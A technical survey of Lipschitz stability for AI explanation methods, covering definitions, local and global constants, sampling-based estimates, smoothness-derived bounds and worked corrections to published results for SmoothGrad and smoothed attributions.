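# Lipschitz bounds on how much an AI model's explanations may change

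## What an explanation is and what a Lipschitz bound says about it

An explanation method takes an AI model and an input and returns an account of what produced the model's output. Doctors, auditors and engineers use these accounts to decide how far to trust a prediction, so the accounts need to be fairly steady. If a trivial change to the input rearranges the explanation, it is hard to know what the explanation was describing. A Lipschitz bound limits the change in the explanation to at most a constant times the change in the input. An explanation method is stable if it satisfies such a bound with a reasonable constant.

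Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinician's note and reports pneumonia. The software displays a heatmap next to the diagnosis, colouring the parts of the X-ray that counted most, and the colour is on the lower right lung. Someone then changes "cough and fever for three days" in the note to "three-day history of fever with cough". The X-ray and the diagnosis stay the same and the model's confidence hardly changes, but the colour is now near the left collarbone. A radiologist who saw only one of the heatmaps would have no reason to suspect that rewording the note could produce the other.

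This case is plausible. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that overlays heatmaps on X-rays. The heatmaps are designed to depend on the text, so a question about a collapsed lung and a question about rib fractures produce different maps on the same image. Those maps should differ, because the questions differ in meaning. But wording alone also affects such models. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 paraphrases, and the yes-or-no answers flipped at rates from 3% to 37%, depending on the model and the dataset. A flipped answer is visible, but in the case above the answer stays the same after the rewording, so someone who watched only the output would notice nothing.

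### What an explanation method returns

An explanation method is, mathematically, a function. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write it as E(f, x), where f is the model, x is the input and E(f, x) is the information that reaches the user. When the model is fixed, we can shorten this to E(x). In the X-ray case, x has two parts, an image and a text, and each kind of input is called a modality. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, a position paper on models with several modalities, allows E(x) to be any of three kinds of object.

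An attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) an importance score. For the clinician's note, it might give "cough" 0.6, "fever" 0.3 and "days" 0.1. A heatmap is also an attribution, with one score per pixel or patch.

Concept scores express how strongly each human-readable concept is present in the model's internal representation. In Agarwal's example, a photograph of a white dog lying next to a bicycle, the concepts include "puppy" and "labrador". After a small change to the image that left the model's caption unchanged, "memes" scored higher than both.

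A circuit is a subset of the model's internal components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out some behaviour. Agarwal reproduces one for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the language model Gemma-2-2b completes with "Austin". The circuit includes components that represent "capital", "Texas" and the act of naming a capital. Suppressing the last of these changes the model's top answer to "Texas".

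Researchers who study stability mostly work with a few techniques. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects the formulas for those that are attribution methods.

- Gradient saliency is the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, i.e. how fast the output changes when that feature alone moves a little.
- Integrated gradients starts from a reference input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies each feature's average by how far that feature moved.
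- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features in random order and credits each with its average effect on the output. An exact answer for d features takes 2^d evaluations, so most software samples.
- LIME switches parts of the input off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients are the attribution.
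- Grad-CAM works on image networks. It takes the spatial maps inside a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each one matches a concept. In the medical model MedGemma 4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature that read 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?".
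- Circuit discovery removes or alters internal components, observes what happens to the output, and keeps the components and connections that turn out to matter.

Most of these names refer to a family of functions, one for each choice of the method's settings. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, evaluated at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the reference (0, 0) splits the credit equally, ½ and ½. With the reference (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature. Neither result is a mistake, because they compare the input with different references, but a stability bound has to apply to one of these functions at a time.

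### The Lipschitz condition

Bounding a change requires a way to measure it. A distance assigns to any two objects a number that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of the two objects' distances to any third object. For lists of numbers, the distance usually comes from a norm, which measures a vector's length. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the distance between v and w is ‖v − w‖. If rewording the note changes its attribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the difference is (0.4, −0.4, 0) and the distance is about 0.57. Circuits are not lists of numbers, so they need a different kind of distance.

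An explanation method satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which carries the name of the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if there is a constant L such that

distance(E(x), E(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′ under consideration. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. One can think of it as the worst exchange rate between input change and explanation change.

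A model with a single input, f(x) = x³/3, can be explained by its gradient, E(x) = x². If x ranges from 0 to 10, the ratio of explanation change to input change for two inputs x and x′ is x + x′, which never exceeds 20, so the global Lipschitz constant is L = 20. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio between a given input and those near it. Within 0.1 of x = 1, it is 2.1, reached at 1.1, where the explanation changes from 1 to 1.21. Within 0.1 of x = 9, it is 18.1. The global bound is true at x = 1 but nearly useless there, because it allows a change of 2 for a step of 0.1, when the actual change is at most 0.21. If x can be any real number, no finite L works globally, although every point still has a finite local constant.

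Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability among the axioms proposed for attribution methods. They state it globally, with one finite L for all pairs of inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that a global bound is wrong for explanations because there is no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs. In their local version, both the constant and the size of the neighbourhood depend on the input at its centre. They estimate the constant by searching the neighbourhood for the largest ratio of explanation change to input change. The local version seems to fit the X-ray case better, since the heatmap for a pneumonia patient doesn't need to resemble the heatmap for a broken rib.

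Some explanations have no Lipschitz bound even locally. Consider a model that returns 0 for negative inputs and x itself for positive ones, a function used in many neural networks. The explanation here is the gradient, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 are 0.002 apart and their explanations are 1 apart, a ratio of 500, and the ratio grows without limit for closer pairs on opposite sides of 0. Yet the model's output never changes by more than its input does. So an explanation can be far less steady than the model it explains, which Subhash and colleagues distinguish from the ordinary case where both are unsteady. At the other extreme, a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so L is 0.

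The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. A single neighbouring input can determine it, even if the explanation changes little everywhere else, so some researchers prefer to average the change over random neighbours. But the worst case can also be typical. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) constructs a one-dimensional model and explanation for which every pair of inputs reaches the bound exactly.

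### Other things that go by the name of stability

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers call the same property "robustness", "stability" or "fidelity". *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, calls it "consistency". Papers also use one word for several properties, which is a worse problem.

Lipschitz bounds on explanations apply to cases like the X-ray one, where the input changes but the model and the explanation software stay the same.

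A hospital that retrains its model worries instead about whether the new model's heatmap for the same X-ray will look like the old one's. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports five training runs of chest X-ray models that differed only in their random initial weights. The overlap between the saliency maps and the regions marked by experts varied substantially from run to run. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures the same kind of variation for text by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other, equivalent models. Here x is constant and f varies, so a bound on how E responds to x does not limit this variation. The systematic review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes a rumour-detection study that used "stability" for a similar property, the agreement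 of feature rankings across cross-validation folds.

An explanation can also change when the method is rerun on the same model and input, because a method that samples returns a slightly different explanation under another random seed. For SHAP by random orderings, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the spread takes four times as many orderings. This kind of change deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it distorts measurements of how much explanations change with the input. If two SHAP runs on an identical input differ by 0.02, an experimenter who moves the input by 0.001 and compares explanations will see a ratio of about 20 from sampling noise alone, and a smaller step makes the ratio larger. Strictly speaking, E is not a function of the input until someone fixes the seed or averages over enough runs to make the noise negligible.

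*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stable" in a sense largely unrelated to those above. It defines an explanation as a set of selected features, and calls it stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added to the set. This is roughly the opposite of a Lipschitz bound, because the explanation varies while the prediction must stay the same.

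### Why people want the bound, and the choices behind it

Subhash and colleagues point out that users tend to assume an explanation for one input also applies to inputs they perceive as similar, and will decide wrongly if it doesn't. An explanation that flips between near-identical patients cannot guide a decision about either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and that only then can it stand in for the complex model there. Subhash and colleagues also describe attacks in which an imperceptible change to a medical image would draw a pixel-based explanation away from a malignant tumour without changing the predicted label. A proven bound would limit how much such an attack could change the explanation.

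A Lipschitz bound limits how much a heatmap can change as the input changes, but a stable heatmap can still consistently highlight the wrong regions. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered patches of X-rays to find which regions changed a model's answer, then compared these with the model's attention heatmap. For several models, the correlation was slightly negative. The property those heatmaps lacked is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

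Even as a statement about steadiness, a bound means little until someone has made four choices, one of which is the set of allowed changes. If the set includes edits that turn a lung with pneumonia into a healthy one, a small L would stop the explanation from changing along with the model's output. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition that allows only minor variations in unimportant features, while *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that inputs that look alike to people may differ in terms of what the model has learned. Agarwal proposes two bounds, one for meaning-preserving changes within a modality and one for the effect of a change in one modality on the explanation of another. The moving heatmap falls under the second, because an edit to the text damages the explanation of the image.

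The input distance matters just as much. The distance between two notes could be the number of changed words or the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, and these can give very different results. Even for images, storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides L by 255 if the heatmaps stay the same. The choice of explanation distance also matters. When an attribution changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the Euclidean distance is 0.14, but a distance based only on the ranking of the words is 0.

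The remaining choice is the tolerance, the largest input change for which the bound has to hold. In the example with E(x) = x², the constant around x = 1 is 2.1 for a tolerance of 0.1, 3 for a tolerance of 1, and 7 for a tolerance of 5.

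## Measuring the constant around one input

For E(x) = x², a line of algebra gives the local Lipschitz constant. LIME applied to a large network has no such formula, so researchers estimate the constant by trying nearby inputs and recording how the explanation changes. Several current measures modify an estimate that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018.

### The 2018 estimate and what it found

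For an input x, the estimate takes four steps.

1. Compute the explanation E(x).
2. Choose a radius ε, and allow as candidates all inputs x′ within ε of x.
3. For a candidate x′, compute E(x′) and the ratio ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, using Euclidean distances.
4. Search for the candidate with the largest ratio, and report that ratio.

The last step is hard because climbing the slope of the ratio requires derivatives that methods such as LIME do not provide, and testing each candidate requires a full run of the explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a fast statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. They allowed 200 evaluations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They used a radius of 0.1 throughout and, for convenience, searched a box instead of a ball, so each feature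 could change by up to 0.1 regardless of the others. In an image of 784 pixels, a corner of that box is 2.8 away from the centre in Euclidean distance.

This search makes little sense for categorical data. The COMPAS dataset describes criminal defendants largely by categories, and no defendant can be a tenth of the way from one category to another. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the largest ratio among only the real data points within the radius. This version takes little compute because the dataset is finite (about 600 test examples for COMPAS), but it is weaker because it doesn't test possible neighbours that are missing from the data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) still uses a measure of this kind, called "discrete local Lipschitz continuity".

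The experiments covered three kinds of data. On standard tabular datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests and explained them with LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, for example, the search found inputs that were extremely close together but had considerably different explanations. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they compared seven explanation methods on a small image network. Random noise barely changed the probability of the predicted digit but changed the explanations considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records the effect on the output. The targeted search changed the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's changed the most.

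The experiment covered only a few photographs from the ImageNet collection because they were too large for repeated searches. For a picture of a bull mastiff given to a ResNet, a standard image network, the search found an altered version that looks almost the same to a person. The model's probability for "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed greatly. This one chosen example shows that such changes happen with a standard network and the simplest attribution method, but not how common they are.

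Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which perturb the input, such as LIME, are less stable than methods which use gradients. However, LIME and SHAP had a smaller search budget, which can make them look more stable because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum. Their sampling noise makes them look less stable because it inflates the ratio. The paper does not report fixing the random seed or measuring the noise, so some of the gap could come from noise. Sampling noise doesn't affect the saliency result, since the gradient is the same every time.

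How much explanations change also depends on the model. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a small neural network.

### Max-sensitivity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ among inputs x′ within the radius. This measure keeps the search over nearby inputs but does not divide by the distance between x′ and x. It can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant times the radius.

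The change deals with explanations that jump. For a model that returns 0 for negative inputs and x for positive ones, the local constant of the gradient is 1,000 at x = 0.001 and a million at x = 0.000001, while max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. Max-sensitivity stays finite for any explanation with bounded scores, and Yeh and colleagues consider it easier to estimate by random sampling for this reason. However, it gives a jump very close to the input the same score as a gradual drift of the same size across the whole neighbourhood.

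Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to length 1 before comparing, so that a method would not look unstable just because its scores were large. On this scale, a distance of 0 means identical explanations, about 1.41 means perpendicular ones, and 2 is the maximum. They drew 50 random neighbours per image, moving each pixel by at most 0.1. On ImageNet, the average max-sensitivity was 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 0.93 for integrated gradients. These changes were large, since a distance of 1.16 corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees. SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input, reduced the two averages to 0.59 and 0.48.

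Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect max-sensitivity score of 0. They therefore also report "infidelity", the average squared difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the actual change. Sarpong and Commey describe both measures as standard.

### Dividing by the change in the model

The 2018 ratio depends on the explanation and the input, but ignores the model's internal computation. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this treats the model as if it behaved the same way on all similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate points on two circles and slightly perturbed a test point. The perturbed points all kept the same predicted class, but the network's internal representation of some of them was closer to that of the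 other class. They argue that a good explanation should change if the model reaches the same answer in a different way.

The three proposed measures have the same numerator, the norm of the percentage change in the explanation, calculated feature by feature. Each measure takes the maximum over neighbours with the same predicted class.

- Relative input stability divides by the norm of the percentage change in the input.
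- Relative representation stability divides by the norm of the percentage change in the model's internal activations, such as the output of a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, the raw class scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. This change is an absolute amount and not a percentage.

Despite the measures' names, a high value means an unstable explanation. The percentages allow comparisons between methods whose scores differ in scale. The second and third measures penalize a change in the explanation less when the model's behavior also changed, and the third doesn't require access to the model's internals.

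Percentage change is undefined for a feature whose value is 0, and tables with yes-or-no columns contain many zeros. Attributions often have entries close to zero, where a trivial change becomes a huge percentage. The published formulas set a minimum for the final denominator, but they don't prevent division by zero or near-zero values inside the two norms.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including a control that assigned scores at random, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. They used 100 test points per dataset and 50 random neighbours per point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the measures that take the model into account, by 12.7% on average. Scores for relative input stability were lower than for the other two measures, but this difference means little because each measure divides by a different quantity.

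*There is More to Attention* (2025) similarly objects that the 2018 ratio penalises correct explanations at inputs where the model is unstable, because a correct explanation will be unstable there too. It instead uses "local surrogate stability", a measure that builds a simple stand-in for the model from the explanation and penalises only explanations that change when the model's behaviour doesn't.

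Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already raised this question, and their answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any erratic reliance on background noise. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs to know which parts of the input the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the model. A measure that doesn't penalize an explanation for changing when the model changes is therefore better suited to debugging than to understanding the phenomenon.

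### The measures on one example

Every measure can be computed exactly for the one-input model f(x) = x³/3, with its gradient E(x) = x² as the explanation. Suppose the model first computes x³ as its internal representation, then divides by 3. The largest values within a radius of 0.1 around x = 1 and x = 9 are as follows.

| Measure | Around x = 1 | Around x = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | 2.1 | 18.1 |
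| Max-sensitivity | 0.21 | 1.81 |
| Relative input stability | 2.1 | 2.01 |
| Relative representation stability | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability | 2.1 | 0.0028 |

Around x = 9, the worst neighbour for the first three measures is 9.1. The explanation rises from 81 to 82.81, and dividing that change of 1.81 by 0.1 gives 18.1. The explanation rises by 2.23% and the input by 1.11%, a ratio of 2.01. For the last two measures, the worst neighbour is 8.9. The explanation falls by 2.21%, the internal value by 3.30% (from 729 to about 705), and the output by 8.01. Dividing 0.0221 by 0.0330 gives 0.67, and dividing 0.0221 by 8.01 gives 0.0028.

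The explanation at x = 9 is about nine times less stable than at x = 1 by the first two measures, about equally stable by the next two, and hundreds of times more stable by the last. The model and the explanation are the same in every row. Relative output stability gives such a low figure at x = 9 because it divides a percentage by an absolute amount, and the outputs there are large.

The radius also affects the measures differently. If it shrinks to 0.05, the local constant at x = 9 barely changes, from 18.1 to 18.05, while max-sensitivity falls by half, to 0.90. Max-sensitivity scores from papers that use different radii are therefore not comparable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use their ratio only to compare methods. They name no ideal value and don't establish how large a value is acceptable.

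### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Each ratio that a search computes comes from an actual pair of inputs, so the true constant is at least that large. It may be larger, because an untried neighbour could give a higher ratio. A high estimate therefore proves that an explanation is unstable, at least if the method is free of sampling noise, but a low one can come from either a stable explanation or a poor search. An upper bound requires a mathematical argument about the model.

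With one input feature the difference is negligible, since a handful of points covers the neighbourhood. With many features it can be very large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose its explanation responds to changes in only one direction and ignores every direction perpendicular to it. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the sensitive one, so moving to a random neighbour changes the explanation very little. The highest estimate from 10 random neighbours is typically about 0.5% of the true constant, and the highest from 500,000 is only about 1.2%. This is an extreme case, because real explanations respond to more than one direction, but it shows why extra random samples help so little.

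Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, measured the effect on image networks by comparing random sampling with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly selects the neighbours whose explanations differ most from the original explanation, then recombines and mutates them. Each method had 500,000 samples per image. The two methods' average estimates of the local Lipschitz constant over 100 images differed widely.

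| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.6 | 65.6 |

Max-sensitivity showed the same pattern, with 11.3 against 192.2 on CelebA. Random sampling also gets the comparison between datasets wrong. It makes explanations for CelebA look about as stable as those for MNIST, while the genetic search finds a constant nearly five times higher for CelebA than for MNIST. The genetic search's figures are also lower bounds, and they may be loose because the algorithm maximised the mean squared difference between explanations rather than the ratio.

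Nearby inputs with very different explanations can be extremely rare. For ten CelebA images, Huang and colleagues estimated the probability that a random neighbour with the same predicted class would have an explanation whose correlation with the original explanation was below 0.4. It was typically about 2 in 100 trillion. They used 35,000 samples and a method that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Plain random sampling would have needed about 900 trillion samples for the same precision.

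Researchers nevertheless keep their searches small, mostly because of the computation required. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that computing max-sensitivity requires rerunning the explanation method for every sample, which can take very long for slow methods. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, each LIME explanation used 1,000 model evaluations, so 50 neighbours of a single input took 50,000. Searching less also produces a better-looking score, which gives researchers an awkward incentive to keep the search small.

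### What researchers report in 2026

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) presents a variant of integrated gradients that starts from a prediction with equal probabilities for all classes instead of a reference image. To test its stability, they perturb 64 ImageNet images per network, each 10 times at random, changing every entry by at most 0.02. They rescale the attributions to length 1 and divide each change in attribution by the length of the perturbation. They keep the largest of the 10 ratios for each image and report the median over the images. They call the result "Max Sensitivity", but it is a sampled Lipschitz ratio because they divide by the input change.

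Martino and Tschiatschek's method had a lower median score than ordinary integrated gradients on two of six networks, including ResNet-18 (0.0758 against 0.0833). Its median was higher on the other four, with the widest gap on Inception-v3 (0.1081 against 0.0381). They conclude that the results show no general stability advantage for their method, and they state that the score is a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound.

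The settings also limit the score. A random perturbation of 150,528 entries, each between −0.02 and 0.02, almost always has a Euclidean length of about 4.5. The attributions are rescaled to length 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart. On a ResNet the score therefore cannot exceed about 0.45, however erratic the explanation is. The score of 0.0758 means that the rescaled attribution moved by about 0.34. The sample almost never includes much closer neighbours, where the ratio could be far higher.

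Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, uses the same settings by default. It computes max-sensitivity from 10 samples with a radius of 0.02, and divides by the length of the original explanation but not by the input change. tint, a library for time series, uses the same sample count and radius for a Lipschitz version. Quantus, an evaluation toolkit, defaults to 200 samples and a bound of 0.2 for max-sensitivity, so it searches a larger neighbourhood more thoroughly than Captum does.

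Other recent papers search somewhat more thoroughly. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tries 50 random directions at a distance of 0.1 on tabular data. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a targeted search to its random one because no finite sample covers every direction of a high-dimensional input. The targeted search uses gradient ascent at the same radius of 0.1 to look for the neighbour whose attribution differs most while the prediction stays the same. It restarts from several points because a single run can stop at a local maximum. The paper reports both sampled and adversarial stability scores. This method needs second derivatives of the model, so it suits gradient-based explanations. For LIME or SHAP, a genetic search can be used instead because it needs only the inputs and the resulting explanations.

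## Deriving a bound from the smoothness of the model

Proving that an explanation is stable requires a property of the model that holds at every nearby input, including those a search did not try. Researchers usually start from smoothness, which can mean that the model's output satisfies a Lipschitz bound or, in a stronger sense, that its gradient does. The weaker property is enough for explanations that only compare outputs, but explanations that use the gradient need the stronger one.

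### Steady outputs with unsteady gradients

The gradient of max(0, x) jumps at zero, so the gradient explanation has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though the output changes gradually. The usual remedy is to replace max(0, x) with a smooth approximation, softplus, defined as ln(1 + e^(bx))/b, which bends more sharply at zero as b increases. Its gradient, 1/(1 + e^(−bx)), is steepest at zero, where its slope is b/4. The gradient explanation of softplus therefore has a Lipschitz constant of b/4, which is 2.5 for b = 10 and 25 for b = 100. The output changes little, since softplus never differs from max(0, x) by more than ln 2/b, about 0.07 for b = 10.

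The value b/4 is the largest second derivative of softplus. The second derivative is the rate at which a gradient explanation changes. With many features, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and the gradient's local Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which this matrix stretches any vector at any point in the neighbourhood. In a model with several modalities, the Hessian entries that involve two modalities determine how a change in one affects the gradient with respect to the other.

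A limit on the model's slope does not limit its second derivative. The function f(x) = 0.01 sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its slope stays between −1 and 1. But its gradient, cos(100x), falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at about x = 0.031, and the gradient's Lipschitz constant is 100. Conversely, a steep function can have a constant gradient, as f(x) = 1000x does.

In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) note that several earlier defences of attributions require a twice-differentiable network, so their users have to replace max(0, x) with softplus. Estimates that use the Hessian directly become impractical for large images, because the Hessian for a photograph of 150,528 numbers has about 23 billion entries.

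### Multiplying the model's constant by the explanation's

A theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* seems to contradict the sine example, because it derives stable explanations from a steady output. If the model's output has Lipschitz constant L_f and the explanation has Lipschitz constant L_E, then an input change of size ε changes the explanation by at most L_E × L_f × ε. In the proof, the input change moves the output by at most L_f × ε, and this moves the explanation by at most L_E times that amount.

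The second step works only if the explanation depends on the input solely through the model's output. The theorem defines the explanation this way, as a function of f(x), although the paper elsewhere defines it as a function of x. Under the theorem's definition, two inputs with the same output must have the same explanation, and most attribution methods violate this. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ returns 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients and SHAP correctly credit the first feature for (1, 0) and the second for (0, 1). Because the outputs are identical, the product bound would allow no difference between the explanations, but they are 1.41 apart. Gradients also violate the condition, since for f(x) = x² the inputs 1 and −1 both give the output 1 but have the gradients 2 and −2.

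An explanation that is the same for every input meets the condition, as does the gradient of a linear model. So do integrated gradients and SHAP when the model has only one feature, because both then return the output minus the output at the reference. The paper's tightness theorem uses an example of this last case, the model f(x) = Lx with the explanation L_E × f(x), for which the bound holds with equality. With L_E = 1, this explanation is integrated gradients with the reference 0. The theorem proves that the product is the smallest possible bound for explanations of this form, but it doesn't extend the bound to other explanations.

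One could instead let L_E be the explanation's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. The explanation then changes by at most L_E × ε, and the bound no longer includes the model's constant. The paper's appendix also proves this version. It is correct, but using it still requires finding L_E, which was the original problem.

The same paper has a result in the opposite direction. If an explanation must change at least in proportion to the output, it cannot be stable where the output jumps. The result is true, but its condition is stricter than it looks. The gradient of a linear model, the paper's own example of perfect stability, violates the condition because the gradient stays constant while the output changes.

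### Averaging the gradient over noise

SmoothGrad makes gradients steadier without changing the model. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse the version that averages the gradient over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the input. They compare it with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws points from the same Gaussian and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. It doesn't weight the points by distance or penalise complexity, and it skips the standard LIME software's step of sorting feature values into bins.

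With unlimited samples, the two methods return the same explanation. The regression coefficient for a feature is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². For Gaussian noise, this ratio equals the average partial derivative, by a result from statistics called Stein's lemma. So a stability bound for either method covers both, even though one needs gradients and the other needs only outputs.

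Suppose the model's gradient is never longer than M. Moving the input from x to x′ shifts the cloud of noisy points. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and only the part where they differ can change the average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the explanation has the Lipschitz constant M/(2σ), which gets smaller as the noise increases. The bound requires no second derivative, and it does not grow with the number of features.

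This constant is too small, as the model f(x) = M|x| shows. Its gradient is −M to the left of zero and M to the right. SmoothGrad returns M × (2Φ(x/σ) − 1), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The slope of this explanation at zero is √(2/π) × M/σ, or about 0.80 M/σ, which exceeds the published limit of 0.50 M/σ. With M = 1 and σ = 0.1, the explanations at −0.01 and 0.01 differ by 0.159, which is 8.0 times the distance between the two points, while the published bound allows 5 times. Rounding off the corner at zero very slightly leaves the slope almost the same, so the corner isn't the cause.

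The discrepancy comes from a missing factor of 2 in the proof. The average gradient can change by at most M times ∫|p − q|, where p and q are the densities of the two clouds. The proof treats this integral as the total variation distance, which is half as large, and then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound that distance by ‖x − x′‖/(2σ). Restoring the factor makes the constant M/σ, and the example satisfies the resulting bound. Calculating the overlap between the two Gaussians exactly, instead of using Pinsker's inequality, lowers the constant to √(2/π) × M/σ. The example reaches this value, so no smaller constant works for every model. The qualitative conclusions about noise and the number of features still hold after the correction.

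The bound applies to the exact average, but software estimates that average from a finite sample of n noisy points. Even if the software reuses the same noise for every input, the explanation of M|x| jumps by 2M/n whenever one of these points crosses zero. The explanation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the jumps shrink as n grows. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the sample size SmoothGrad needs for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Their bound on the sample size for C-LIME grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

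Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. They trained small networks on simulated data and on real data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, then compared each test point's explanation with those of 10 random neighbours. The largest difference approached zero as the sample grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples and ended closer to zero than C-LIME. A smaller σ made the explanations steady with fewer samples, although the bound gets worse as σ shrinks. This is probably because less noise reduces sampling error, and because these networks used a smooth activation function, so their gradients were fairly steady before any smoothing.

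SmoothGrad doesn't change the model, so the model's accuracy stays the same. The explanation is less faithful, though, because it describes a smoothed copy of the model. For M|x| with σ = 0.1, the gradient at x = 0.05 is M, but SmoothGrad gives 0.38M, and the gap grows with σ.

### Certifying the direction of a smoothed attribution

Wang and Kong also average attributions over noise, but they draw it uniformly from a ball of radius r and try to guarantee the direction of the result. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The method works for any network and any attribution with a limited length, and requires no retraining.

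Let h be the smoothed attribution at x, and let M be the maximum length of an unsmoothed attribution. Perturbing the input moves the ball and changes h by at most a = M × V_U/V_S, where V_S is the volume of the ball and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the original and moved balls. Wang and Kong state that the cosine similarity between the smoothed attributions before and after the perturbation is then at least ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + a²).

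This formula comes from a shift perpendicular to h, but a shift that also points slightly backwards turns the vector further. The function M|x| is again a counterexample. At two points on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it, the averaged gradients are opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1, yet the formula guarantees at least 0.45 as long as the balls overlap. The correct lower limit is √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) if a is less than ‖h‖, and there is no guarantee otherwise. For small shifts the correction is minor. If a is half of ‖h‖, the limit falls from 0.89 to 0.87.

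A more serious limitation is that two balls in a high-dimensional space barely overlap unless their centres are extremely close. For an image of 150,528 numbers, moving the ball by 1% of its radius leaves an overlap of only about 5%. Even in the best case, the corrected guarantee requires a ball whose radius is nearly 300 times the size of the perturbation.

Smoothing had mixed effects against actual attacks. For a network with standard training, it raised the rank correlation between the attacked and original integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.38. For three networks trained for robustness, it lowered the correlation, in one case from 0.51 to 0.45.

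### Attributions that remove features

SHAP, LIME and occlusion remove features and compare the model's outputs rather than using its gradient, so their explanations can have a finite Lipschitz constant even when the gradient does not. For example, the gradient of max(0, x) has no finite Lipschitz constant, but SHAP with the reference 0 returns max(0, x) itself, which has a constant of 1.

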